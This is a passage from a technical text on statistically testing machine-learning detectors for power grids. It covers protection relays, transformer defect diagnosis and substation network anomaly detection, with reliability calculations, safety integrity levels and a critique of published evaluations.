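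The one-in-six limit may be harder to meet than it looks, because the model has to meet it on the defects that sampling misses, which may be harder to detect. If the model uses the oil results as an input, it will probably miss many of the same defects, and sampling will then add much less protection than assumed in the calculation.

### An automatic use: tripping a line

Now suppose the utility installs a learned relay on each of 200 lines, and each line has an electrical fault about once every two years. The relay opens the breaker directly.

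If the model misses a fault, a conventional backup relay clears it, but the outage is wider. The utility decides it can accept one such outage in ten years. The 200 lines have about 1,000 faults in that time, so the limit is one missed trip in 1,000 faults.

The backup relay does not prevent false trips. The N-1 rule should cover one such trip, but not several at once. The 200 relays together run for 1.75 million hours a year. If the utility accepts just under two false trips a year across all of them, each relay may trip falsely about once in a million hours.

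According to Stewart and colleagues, an AI system can fall short by being unavailable, inaccurate or slow. The transformer list could be a week late without much harm. But if the relay's output arrives 100 milliseconds late, or never arrives because the program has frozen, the effect is the same as a missed trip, and the tester should count it as one.

Stewart and colleagues recommend running a model alongside human operators first and giving it more autonomy once it meets clear criteria, such as its recommendations proving correct 99% of the time. That accuracy might be enough for charging a battery, but it would allow this relay ten times as many missed trips as its limit permits. A single percentage also would not show how many of the errors were false trips.

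### Safety integrity levels

Engineers in other industries often express such limits as safety integrity levels (SILs), which come from IEC 61508, the standard discussed in the previous section. Each of the four levels has two numerical ranges.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
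|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A demand is an occasion when the function has to act, such as a fault on the protected line. The relay's limit of one missed trip in 1,000 faults lies on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. A false trip can happen at any moment, so the natural measure is failures per hour. Hours without a demand provide evidence about false trips but not about missed trips, because a relay that never trips would also get through them without an error.

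A SIL often leaves out false trips. In a chemical plant, shutting down is usually the safe state, so engineers normally class an unnecessary shutdown as a safe failure. On a power grid, however, disconnecting a healthy line can start a blackout, as it did in Chile. A supplier's SIL 3 certificate for a relay may therefore cover only missed trips, leaving the utility to set its own limit on false trips.

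The numbers also apply mainly to hardware that wears out. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a summary of a related standard for machinery, describes them as limits on "dangerous random hardware failures". Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) points out that IEC 61508 sets no such explicit numerical requirement for software. An annex lists how many failure-free demands or hours would support each level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the annex is informative rather than mandatory, and Ladkin considers it an unhelpful guide. A tester who understands the calculation behind such figures does not need the annex.

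### The rule of three

Suppose a relay misses a fault with probability p, and each test fault is an independent trial. The chance that it handles n faults without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure probability after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A limit of one missed trip in 1,000 faults therefore requires about 3,000 faults without a miss. For failures per hour, the chance of running t hours without a failure at rate λ is e^(−λt), so the 95% upper limit on λ is about 3/t. A limit of one false trip in a million hours requires about 3 million hours without one, or 342 years on one device. The upper end of the SIL 3 range would require ten times as long.

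Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence means software worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test. It does not mean that the relay has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. They give the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where a hard-wired backup protection system had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. By this formula, showing with 99% confidence that the system meets that target takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. The station's software-based main system had a less strict target of one failure in 1,000 demands.

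A relay also needs to be much better than its limit to have a good chance of passing. One that misses one fault in 10,000, ten times better than required, would still fail the 3,000-fault test about a quarter of the time. The test plan can allow for misses from the start, but it then needs more faults, about 4,700 to allow one miss or 6,300 to allow two.

If engineers retrain the relay after a miss, the earlier clean results came from a different model. In safety-critical work, testers normally have to remove any fault they find in the system, and Littlewood and Wright studied how many clean tests to require afterwards. For a retrained network, the cautious approach is to restart the count of clean tests from zero.

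Advisory models have looser error limits, but there is often less data to test them on. To show that the transformer model misses no more than one defect in six, the utility needs 17 confirmed defects if the model misses none, or 27 if it misses one. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a utility with only a dozen transformer failures on record. Even if the model caught all twelve, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be 22%, above the 17% allowed.

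### When the trials are not independent

A single relay would take 342 years to accumulate 3 million hours of testing. Pooling the 200 relays cuts this to about 20 months, but they all run the same trained network, so their errors may coincide.

Suppose a particular waveform makes every relay trip falsely at once, taking out 200 lines, and it crosses the region once every five years on average. Each relay then trips falsely about once in 43,800 hours, 23 times the allowed rate. There is still about a 71% chance that the waveform does not appear during the 20 months and the fleet's record stays clean. If the trips were independent, 3 million clean hours at that rate would be practically impossible.

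Faults have the same problem. A storm that causes 40 similar short circuits in one evening provides much less evidence than 40 faults spread over different seasons and grid conditions. Even if every fault were independent, the 200 lines would take 30 years to produce 3,000 faults, so testers rely heavily on simulation.

Counting data windows can inflate the figures much faster. A relay might examine the last 20 milliseconds of current and make a new decision every millisecond, so neighbouring windows share 95% of their data. One quiet hour with no false trips contains 3.6 million windows, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of less than one false trip per million windows. That limit is equivalent to three false trips an hour, because the relay has still been tested for only one hour.

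Simulated cases are easy to produce, but they are often near copies of each other. If a team creates 3,000 cases by adding slightly different noise to 30 simulated faults, the evidence may be closer to that from 30 trials, for which the upper limit is about 10%. A team that retrains after each miss and then repeats the same 3,000 cases will probably get a run with no misses eventually, partly because it has fitted the model to those cases. The final test needs cases that nobody used for training or for choosing between versions. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of fault in the simulator, and Stewart and colleagues note that simulated data often leaves out rare cases that occur on real grids.

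Salako and Zhao worked out how badly dependence between trials can affect the calculation. In their model, x is the overall chance of failure and λ is the chance that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the trials are independent and the rule of three applies. If λ equals 1, every demand has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of a clean test is 1 − x, however long the test. Software that fails one demand in 100 on average would then pass a test of a million demands 99% of the time.

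They then considered an assessor who had a 5% suspicion that successes and failures cluster. Under the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that suspicion, the assessor's confidence in the software first rose with each clean result, then peaked and fell towards zero. This happens because a very long clean run can suggest that the tests are too easy or that the checking program is missing errors. It is a worst case, and an assessor who can rule out those explanations need not accept it. The result is a good reason to plant a few known errors in the test records and see whether the checking program finds them.

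### What prior evidence and backup protection can add

Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose engineers have good reason to assign an 80% probability that a relay misses one fault in 10,000, and a 20% probability that it misses one in 200. If the relay then detects 500 test faults without a miss, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the lower miss rate from 80% to 98%. Had the engineers started at 20%, the same result would raise it to only 74%. Much of the apparent saving in trials therefore comes from the starting belief, which needs its own supporting evidence. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) let the assessor state only the parts of the starting belief that the evidence supports, then calculate the worst result consistent with those parts.

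For conventional software, a careful development process can justify some confidence that the program contains no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes combining that confidence with a record of failure-free operation. If there is a 90% chance that a program is free of faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it will handle any number of future demands without failing. This argument is hard to apply to a neural network because its developers normally expect it to get some inputs wrong, even if good engineering removes the errors in the surrounding code.

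Operating history from other sites is more promising if it comes from the same version under similar grid conditions. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2016) requires detailed logs and a history with no failures, not even masked ones. On a grid, backup protection can easily mask a failure. If the machine-learning relay misses a fault and the backup clears it, the history may show only that the fault was cleared, unless someone compares the two relays' records.

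A backup relay can also reduce the testing needed by allowing a looser limit for the model. Suppose the utility wants no more than one fault in 100,000 to escape both relays. Showing that the learned relay meets this limit alone would take about 300,000 test faults with no misses. If the backup misses one fault in 100, the learned relay needs to miss no more than one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 test faults to show. Layer-of-protection analysis, one of the example methods in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), multiplies probabilities in this way.

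Multiplying the two relays' failure probabilities is valid only if the relays fail independently. They may share a voltage sensor, a station battery or the breaker. If a dead battery disables both relays during one fault in 10,000, together they will miss at least one fault in 10,000, however well the model performs.

This arrangement also doesn't help with false trips, because either relay can open the breaker. The utility could make false trips rarer by requiring both relays to agree before tripping, but a miss by either relay would then leave the fault connected. The learned relay would therefore need a stricter limit on missed trips and a longer test to show that it meets that limit.

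## Testing detectors that can trip a circuit breaker

A limit of one missed trip in 1,000 faults means little until the tester has defined a miss. For a detector that can open a breaker, the tester first defines the protection task, then splits the data by whole event, restricts the model to samples that a relay would already have, sets a false-trip limit, and chooses the operating threshold on validation data, in that order. The tester then counts false trips, missed trips and delay on events not used in any earlier step.

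Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, followed this order with three learned detectors and a simpler reference method. They used a public set of 9,022 simulated short circuits, which *PROTECT-90* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The simulated grid has three busbars at 90 kilovolts, with two parallel lines between each neighbouring pair. Each one-second event contains one short circuit. The simulator records the voltage and current of all three phases at both ends of each line, which gives 48 waveforms from eight locations. The line lengths, the load, the strength of the surrounding grid and the resistance of the fault vary between events.

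### Defining the task

A relay has to detect a fault and establish that it is on the relay's own line. High accuracy on one of these tasks is weak evidence of high accuracy on the other. *One-Cycle Fault Classification and Faulted-Line Identification on the PROTECT-90 Dataset* (Abukhousa, Qwbaiban and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network trained to identify the type of fault and the faulted line from one cycle of data. With all 48 waveforms, the network identified the fault type correctly in 99.84% of cases and the line in 100%. With the six waveforms from a single location, it still identified the type in 99% of cases, but the line in only 65%. With voltages alone, it identified the line in 53%. Two parallel lines share the same busbars, so their voltages are similar whichever line has the fault.

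The models in the detector study signal only that there is a fault somewhere on the four lines, and do not identify which breaker should open. The study counts a trip whenever a model's score passes the threshold.

Details like these determine what a score means, so Oelhaf and colleagues, in their August 2026 framework, ask every study of learned protection to report seven dimensions. The right-hand column applies them to the detector study.

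| Dimension | What a study should state | The detector study on PROTECT-90 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection objective | The task and what the output means in operation | Detect a fault anywhere on four lines |
| Physical system | Grid, voltage, operating conditions, range of faults, source of the data | Simulated 90 kV double line; fault resistance up to 10 ohms |
| Measurements | Which signals, from where, and how well synchronised | 48 ideal, synchronised waveforms |
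| Timing | Window length, step between windows, reference time | 20 ms windows, one decision every 2.5 ms |
| Targets and valid samples | How windows get their labels and which ones the study discards | Fault or no fault; a 20 ms gap after the fault ends |
| Training and validation | How the data are split and what is fitted on each part | Split by event; threshold from separate validation events |
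| Outputs | Error rates, breakdowns, variation and run time | Errors by stage of the event; delay without computing time |

The framework's own case study, on naming fault types, illustrates why these choices need reporting. No fault begins in 89.7% of its windows, so a model that always predicts that no fault begins is 89.7% accurate. The study instead used a score that gives rare fault types the same weight as common ones, and that model would score only about 0.09 out of 1. Window length also mattered for a method based on decision trees, which scored 0.42 with 10-millisecond windows and 0.98 with 30-millisecond windows, while a neural network scored almost 0.99 with both.

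### Keeping each event on one side of the split

When a detector examines a 20-millisecond window of data every 2.5 milliseconds, neighbouring windows share seven-eighths of their samples. If the tester assigns windows to training and test sets at random, most test windows will have a near-copy in the training set. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in sensor data from machines. A model can then score well by memorising individual events, which will not help it detect new faults on a real line.

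The remedy is to keep all windows from one event in the same set. The detector study divided its events into five groups and used each group of about 1,800 in turn as the test set. Of the remaining events, it trained on 85% and used the other 15%, about 1,080, to choose the threshold. It ran this procedure three times with different random starting points, which gave 15 evaluations of each detector. If the tester scales each input using its average and spread across the whole dataset, some information about the test events still reaches the model.

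Even when the data are split by event, the test events resemble the training events, because both come from the same simulated lines and eight locations. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) points out that such a test cannot show whether a model has learned about faults in general or about one relay's measurements.

### Using only the samples a relay would have

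An analysis of stored recordings can easily use data that a relay would not yet have when making its decision. *Latency-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Real-Time Cyber-Physical Attack and Fault Classification* (Abukhousa, Zonouz and Meliopoulos, 2026) openly reports smoothing its models' outputs over one cycle centred on the moment being classified, which requires outputs from up to 8.3 milliseconds later. The fastest model took 3.4 milliseconds on average to identify an event, but that time appears to run only to the centre of the smoothing window, so a relay would have had to wait nearly 12 milliseconds.

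In the same study, the full calculation added 50 to 90 milliseconds on a rented cloud computer, which could use up most of the time a relay and breaker normally take to clear a fault. The small network that Abukhousa and colleagues later tested on PROTECT-90 needed only half a millisecond to compute, though it first had to collect 20 milliseconds of data. The testers also used the simulator's records to start its data window at the exact moment the fault began, whereas a relay in service has to detect that moment itself.

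The detector study avoids these problems by dating each decision to the end of its window. It then sorts the windows into five stages: those that end well before the fault, those that end within 40 milliseconds before it, the first to end after the fault begins (onset), later ones that end during the fault (developed fault), and those that end at least 20 milliseconds after it is over. The study leaves out windows that end less than 20 milliseconds after the fault because they still contain some fault data.

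### Fixing the limit and choosing the threshold

A detector gives each window a score and signals a fault if the score passes the operating threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults and causes more false trips. Oelhaf and colleagues fixed their limit in advance at one false trip per 1,000 non-fault windows. They then chose the threshold τ that

minimises M(τ), subject to F(τ) ≤ 0.001

where M is the share of developed-fault windows that the detector misses and F is the share of non-fault windows on which it trips, both measured on the validation events. In practice, a program tries every score in the validation data as a threshold, discards those that break the limit, and keeps the one with the fewest misses.

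A threshold that only just meets the limit on validation data has no safety margin. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, generated 1,000 artificial datasets and set a threshold on each in this way. Only about half of the thresholds met the limit on the true distribution. Their remedy is to allow fewer errors on the validation data. If k of n independent non-fault cases pass the threshold, the chance that the true false-trip rate exceeds the limit α is at most

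Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. Suppose the limit is a false signal in 1% of events, and the tester has 1,000 validation events. The obvious threshold lets 10 of them through, and the formula gives a 58% chance of breaking the limit. To bring that below 5%, the tester has to raise the threshold until only four get through.

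In the detector study, 17 of the 60 evaluations exceeded the limit on the test events, and the worst reached 1.9 times the limit. The study reported these results uncorrected because any correction would have used test data. The formula does not apply directly to the study's roughly 320,000 non-fault validation windows, because overlapping windows are not independent. Counting one result per event would come much closer to independence.

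Some detectors can also give no output when their confidence is low. *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) reports accuracies of up to 99.88% on stored data, but models that combine several learners gave a confident output on only 10 to 48% of streamed data. In a relay, a missing output during a fault counts as a missed trip, as does an output that arrives too late.

### Four detectors at the same false-trip limit

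Two of the learned detectors used the same 304 quantities calculated from the waveforms, such as peak values and high-frequency content. One was a set of boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of those before it. The other was logistic regression, which adds up the quantities with learned weights. The third detector was a convolutional neural network, which learns its own filters from the raw waveforms. The reference method measured how unbalanced the three phase currents were, a quantity that conventional relays also use. These are the averages over all 15 evaluations:

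| | Boosted trees | Neural network | Logistic regression | Current-imbalance reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score (AUC) | 0.99999 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 | 0.970 |
| False trips, all non-fault windows | 0.079% | 0.078% | 0.092% | 0.089% |
| Missed trips, developed fault | 0.007% | 0.008% | 1.99% | 38.3% |
| Missed trips, onset | 2.1% | 10.8% | 29.3% | 99.97% |
| Median delay | 1.3 ms | 1.5 ms | 1.8 ms | 10.2 ms |
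| Delay not exceeded in 95% of detected faults | 2.4 ms | 3.0 ms | 14.0 ms | 20.7 ms |
| Faults with no signal within 40 ms | 0 | 0 | 0.23% | 25.5% |
| Events with a false signal after the fault | 11.3% | 12.7% | 16.8% | 19.1% |

Most research papers report the AUC (first row), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fault window scores higher than a randomly chosen non-fault window. All three learned detectors have an AUC above 0.999, but logistic regression missed about 280 times as many developed-fault windows as the boosted trees at almost the same false-trip rate.

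The AUC hides this because it averages performance over thresholds that nobody would use. It can also be written as

AUC = ∫ D(u) du, from u = 0 to 1

where D(u) is the share of faults detected at a false-trip rate of u. The part of the range below one false trip in 1,000 can add at most 0.001 to the total. A detector that missed every single fault at the study's limit could therefore still have an AUC of 0.999.

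The median delays can be shorter than the 2.5 milliseconds between decisions because a fault can begin at any point in that interval. The average wait for the next decision is 1.25 milliseconds, and the boosted trees usually signalled at that first decision. The delays exclude the time taken by filtering, communications, computing and the breaker itself, and they cover only faults that eventually produced a signal.

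Logistic regression failed to signal 0.23% of faults within 40 milliseconds, more than twice the limit of one in 1,000 set for the learned relay in the previous section. The boosted trees and the neural network signalled every fault in time, but each test included too few faults to show that they meet the limit. Each evaluation trained a new version of the model and tested it on roughly 1,700 faults that lasted long enough to count. With no failures in that many faults, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 570.

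Logistic regression also stopped signalling before the fault ended in 11% of events, compared with 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the neural network. This would matter in a relay that waits for several positive decisions in a row before it trips.

The averages also depend on the mix of faults. PROTECT-90 contains roughly equal numbers of four fault types, whereas most faults on real transmission lines involve a single phase. Suppose single-phase faults made up 80% of the total and the other three types shared the rest equally. Logistic regression missed 4.8% of windows with single-phase faults, so its overall miss rate would double to about 4%. The reference method missed only 7.4% of those windows but 98.6% of the ones with three-phase faults, which leave the currents balanced, so its overall miss rate would fall from 38% to about 16%.

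### From false trips per window to false trips per event

Most of the false trips came after the fault was over. For the boosted trees, the false-trip rate was 0.138% of windows after the fault cleared, compared with about 0.01% before the fault. The likely cause is the disturbance that briefly remains in the voltages and currents after a fault ends. Across the four detectors, the rate after clearing was only 0.12 to 0.16% of windows, but each detector gave at least one false signal after the fault in 11.3 to 19.1% of events.

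A detector has many chances to be wrong in each event. The study's figures imply about 160 decisions after clearing, spread over 0.4 seconds, and any one of them could open a breaker. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one false signal in n decisions would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.00138 and n = 160, the formula gives 20% for the boosted trees, compared with an observed 11.3%. For all four detectors, it gives between 18% and 23%.

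The formula gives too high a figure because the windows overlap, so a disturbance that triggers one false decision often triggers the next as well. The boosted trees averaged 0.22 false decisions per event after clearing, and these fell in 11.3% of the events, or about two in each affected event. If all 160 decisions in an event always agreed, only 0.14% of events would have a false signal. If false decisions tend to cluster, the true figure lies between that and the result for independent decisions, and the only way to find it is to count events. The formula is still a quick way to see that a small rate per window may add up to a serious problem.

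The timing of these false signals makes them worse. On a real grid, the breakers have just disconnected a faulted line, and its current has moved to the neighbouring lines. A false trip on one of those would be the second loss in under a second, which the N-1 rule does not cover. Suppose breakers clear one fault near a relay each year. If the relay gave a false signal after 11.3% of these faults, it would do so about once every nine years, or every 78,000 hours. The limit in the previous section was one in a million hours.

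A stricter limit reduces these false signals, but the detector misses more faults. At a limit of one false trip in 10,000 windows, the boosted trees gave a false signal after the fault in 1.6% of events and missed 0.2% of developed-fault windows. The neural network gave a false signal in 2.1% of events and missed 0.04% of the windows. At one false trip in 100,000 windows, false signals fell to 0.2% of events for the trees and 0.3% for the network, but missed windows rose to 1.6% and 3.1%. Neither detector is better at every limit, so a tester has to set the limit before comparing them. The strictest thresholds are also unreliable, because each was based on no more than three false trips in the validation data.

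Requiring two or three positive decisions in a row might remove many false signals, with an added delay of 2.5 to 5 milliseconds. The study did not test such a rule, but its recorded decisions could be used to do so.

### What the simulation leaves out

Every event in PROTECT-90 includes an electrical fault, so the study could count false trips only just before and after a fault. A relay in service also has to ignore ordinary switching. When a utility energises a transformer, for example, the iron core can saturate, and the transformer then draws several times its rated current for a fraction of a second. Switching also causes sudden jumps and high-frequency content in the waveforms, which two of the learned detectors use as inputs. The false-trip rate of these two detectors during switching is unknown and could be much higher than the rate in the table.

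Real recordings suggest that this is hard. *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector made of hand-written rules on 12,053 recordings from the French 90-kilovolt grid, 300 of which were reviewed by eye. The detector found 96.6% of the faults but also signalled a fault in 24% of the recordings that had none, mostly because of switching and similar disturbances. These results are only loosely comparable with those on PROTECT-90, because the detector was built to mark recordings for later analysis and deliberately favoured catching faults, and because the recordings were of disturbances, not quiet operation. But the non-fault disturbances are the kind of event missing from the simulation.

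The simulated measurements are also ideal. Real relays receive their signals through instrument transformers, which can distort the current during a fault. A full test would include this distortion, as well as noisy or missing measurements. The simulated faults have resistances of at most 10 ohms, but a fault through a tree or from a conductor lying on dry ground can have a far higher resistance. All three learned detectors missed the most trips in the quarter of faults with the highest resistance, so their results may not hold above 10 ohms.

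The reference method lacks the distance and ordinary overcurrent functions of a fully configured relay, either of which could detect the balanced faults it missed. The study therefore compares learned detectors fairly with each other but does not show that they outperform conventional protection. NERC's count of incorrect operations in the field cannot show this either. According to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), the count covers failures of the composite protection system, meaning all the protection that works together for one piece of equipment. A detector's miss does not count if another relay in the same system clears the fault as intended.

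Studies in this field normally depend on simulation. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) found that only 16% of the 119 studies mentioned earlier used real-world data and only 1.7% released their code or models. It also found that most of the tests assumed measurements without noise, gaps or delay. Confidentiality rules often prevent utilities from sharing recordings, and the recordings they do share may lack labels. The French collection, for instance, does not record which disturbances were faults.

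A utility with its own archive could still measure false trips with fairly little work, because engineers would need to examine only the recordings in which the detector signalled a fault. Measuring missed trips takes far more work, since a missed fault could be in any of the other recordings.

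## Testing detectors of developing equipment defects and abnormal substation traffic

Utilities usually confirm far fewer serious equipment defects than electrical faults, so tests of detectors for slowly developing defects often rely on very few cases. An alarm helps only if someone inspects the equipment, so the tester also has to find out how many alarms are correct and whether they come early enough to act on.

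### What the measurements reveal

These detectors infer defects from their effects. In a transformer, overheating or electrical discharge breaks down some of the oil and paper insulation into gases, which dissolve in the oil. Acetylene suggests arcing, and ethylene suggests severe overheating. Hydrogen suggests partial discharge, in which small sparks cross a weak spot without bridging the whole insulation. Laboratories measure the gases in oil samples, and some transformers carry sensors that measure them continuously. *Research progress of online monitoring techniques for dissolved gas analysis* describes one type of optical sensor that now matches laboratory sensitivity but still needs regular calibration and more long-term field data. Calibration matters in testing because a drifting sensor can produce the same slow rise in readings as a worsening defect.

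Partial discharge also gives off radio pulses, which an antenna can pick up along with interference from other equipment. An infrared camera shows surface temperature, so it can find a loose outdoor joint but may miss damp insulation deep inside a component. Its readings also depend on load. Because heating grows with the square of the current, a joint 10 °C warmer than its neighbours at half load could be about 40 °C warmer at full load. A model that is given temperatures but not currents may mostly learn how heavily the line was loaded.

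For circuit breakers, engineers measure the time between the trip signal and the contacts separating. Hardened grease or a weak coil can slow the mechanism. The first operation after months idle is the most informative, because it may free a sticking part and make the next result look normal.

Network detectors examine the messages that devices send each other. In many modern substations, devices follow the IEC 61850 standard and send breaker positions and trip commands as GOOSE messages. When something changes, a device sends a message at once and then repeats it at growing intervals. Each message carries a status number, which goes up with each change, and a sequence number, which goes up with each repetition. Moore (2026) explains in *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* that the protocol has no built-in encryption or authentication, so an attacker on the network can forge or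 replay messages. A jump in the sequence number could therefore come from an attack, but also from a lost packet or a restarted device.

### Known defects and unfamiliar behaviour

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples, such as gas readings from transformers with arcing, overheating or no defect. It can identify the type of defect, but only if the training data contained enough examples of it. Novelty detection needs only normal data and flags whatever doesn't fit. It can catch a defect that nobody has seen before, but it can't distinguish a harmful event from a harmless unusual one.

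Lozano-Paredes, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks*, used autoencoders for novelty detection. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal traffic it rebuilds normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as an anomaly score:

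e = (1/m) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

Here m is the number of quantities that describe a stretch of traffic, xⱼ is a measured value and x̂ⱼ the rebuilt one.

Suppose four quantities describe half a second of messages, each scaled so that its normal spread is about 1. On ordinary traffic, the detector's rebuilt values are off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a score (the mean squared error) of 0.025. If an attacker then suppresses some messages, the rebuilt range of sequence numbers might be off by 2.6 and the largest jump between them by 1.8, while the other two quantities are off by 0.1. The score rises to (6.76 + 3.24 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4, or about 2.5, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 raises an alarm. About two-thirds of the score comes from the range of sequence numbers, so an engineer can start the investigation there.

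Lozano-Paredes and colleagues set their thresholds by fitting a statistical distribution to the largest errors on normal traffic. The training traffic came from a working high-voltage substation belonging to Red Eléctrica, but no breaker switched and no relay tripped during the recordings. A genuine trip produces a burst of new messages, and such a model might well flag them because they were absent from its training data. The test data for a novelty detector should therefore include switching, relay tests, device restarts and maintenance work, which are normal but rarely appear in a quiet recording.

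### Splitting the records and checking the labels

Oil samples from one transformer resemble each other, much as overlapping windows from one electrical fault do. The tester should therefore keep all records from one asset together in either the training set or the test set, preferably along with those from its sister units from the same factory. In a second split, the tester divides the records by date, training the model on those up to a certain year and testing it on later ones, as in real use.

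How data is split between training and testing can affect a detector's score more than the choice of model. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) examined a public set of power-system attack recordings. When rows were split at random, 45.8% of test rows had a near-copy in the training data, usually from a few positions away in the same file. The dataset's customary split, which also puts rows from the same file in both training and test data, gave a score of 0.906. When whole files were held out for testing and the data was capped at 2,000 rows, carefully tuned boosted trees beat random guessing by only 0.032.

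Splitting the data by date can have a similar effect. In *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a study of water-quality monitoring, the same model had an F1 score of 0.976 on a random split and 0.341 on a chronological one. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases detected) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

The water data had another flaw that could easily occur in transformer records. The "abnormal" label came from a threshold rule over eight sensor columns, and the model received those same columns as inputs. A single decision tree recovered the label 99.5% of the time. If a utility labels its transformers with a standard gas-ratio rule and then trains a model on the same gases, a high score means the model has copied the rule. The best labels come from opening the transformer, but utilities usually open only the ones they already suspect,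 so "normal" often means nobody has found a defect yet in the rest.

### A test on field data from transformers

*Characterizing the Moderate-Class Diagnostic Bottleneck in ML-Based Transformer Defect Diagnosis* (Udeh, Pirker and Prossegger, 2026) tested nine models on oil-gas records from an Austrian company, split by transformer. Experts had rated 944 records normal, 136 moderate and 17 faulty. The model with the highest average F1, a set of boosted trees, was 91.4% accurate. A program that always answered "normal" would have been 86.1% accurate.

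The moderate cases are the ones worth catching early, and the boosted trees rated 83.3% of them normal. A model that misses that many cannot have an F1 above 0.29 for the class, but the paper reports 0.68, so the two figures probably come from different parts of the data. The 83.3% would fit 20 misses in 24 records, and the true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 95%. The weakness still looks real, because the paper's second- and third-best models also rated 50 to 60% of the moderate cases normal, and the gas readings of moderate and normal cases overlap heavily.

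The final test set had 54 records and, at the overall rate of 1.5%, would contain about one fault, which is too few to show how well the models detect severe cases. The experts who labelled the records may also have relied mainly on the same gas readings as the models. If so, the test measured how well the models agree with the experts, and both would miss a defect that leaves no trace in the gases.

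### Existing rules and warning time

Testers should compare a learned model with the diagnostic rules that engineers already use, on the same records. One such rule, the Duval triangle, identifies the type of defect by plotting the relative amounts of methane, ethylene and acetylene on a map. *Dissolved Gas Analysis-Based Power Transformer Fault Diagnosis Using Random Forest* (Adu-Gyamfi, 2024) cites an earlier comparison on 201 field cases, in which a learned method was right in 89%, the Duval triangle in 79% and an IEC ratio method in 59%.

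That advantage could disappear at another utility. In Adu-Gyamfi's own experiment, a student project, a classifier was right on 84% of held-out records from its original source and about 67% from two other collections. All 589 of the original records came from transformers with a confirmed defect, so the experiment tested whether the classifier could identify a defect but could not measure how often it would raise an alarm on a healthy transformer.

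Correct alarms can still come too late. *Power Transformer Health Index and Life Span Assessment* (2025) points out that periodic tests can miss deterioration between inspections. Suppose a defect shows in the oil for D months before failure, the utility takes a sample every T months, and it needs L months to arrange an outage for repair. Even a perfect model can give a useful warning in at most

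(D − L) / T

of cases, as long as the result is between 0 and 1. With eight months of visible gas, yearly samples and two months to arrange the outage, that is half. A better model would not raise this limit, whereas sampling every six months would remove it.

The tester can measure warning time by replaying each transformer's history in date order, giving the model only what the utility knew at the time, and recording the time from the first lasting alarm to the failure or confirmed defect. An alarm that gives less than L months of warning counts as a miss. Because a detector that is always in alarm would have the longest warning time, the tester also has to report the false-alarm rate.

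### Moving a network detector to another substation

Moore trained five detectors on simulated GOOSE traffic and tested them, without retraining, on recordings from a laboratory with different devices. One, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was trained on labelled attacks. The other four were autoencoders trained only on normal traffic, and three of them processed several messages in sequence.

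| Detector | Messages judged together | F1, original data | F1, other laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1 | 0.952 | 0.141 |
| Simple autoencoder | 1 | 0.583 | 0.141 |
| GRU autoencoder | 5 | 0.874 | 0.198 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 10 | 0.869 | 0.257 |
| RNN autoencoder | 10 | 0.864 | 0.257 |

Moore concluded, with some caution, that detectors which read sequences transfer better. The last column suggests a less flattering explanation. Very different models have identical scores whenever they judge the same number of messages together. A detector that flags everything finds every attack, and its precision equals the share p of cases that are attacks, so its F1 is

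2p / (1 + p)

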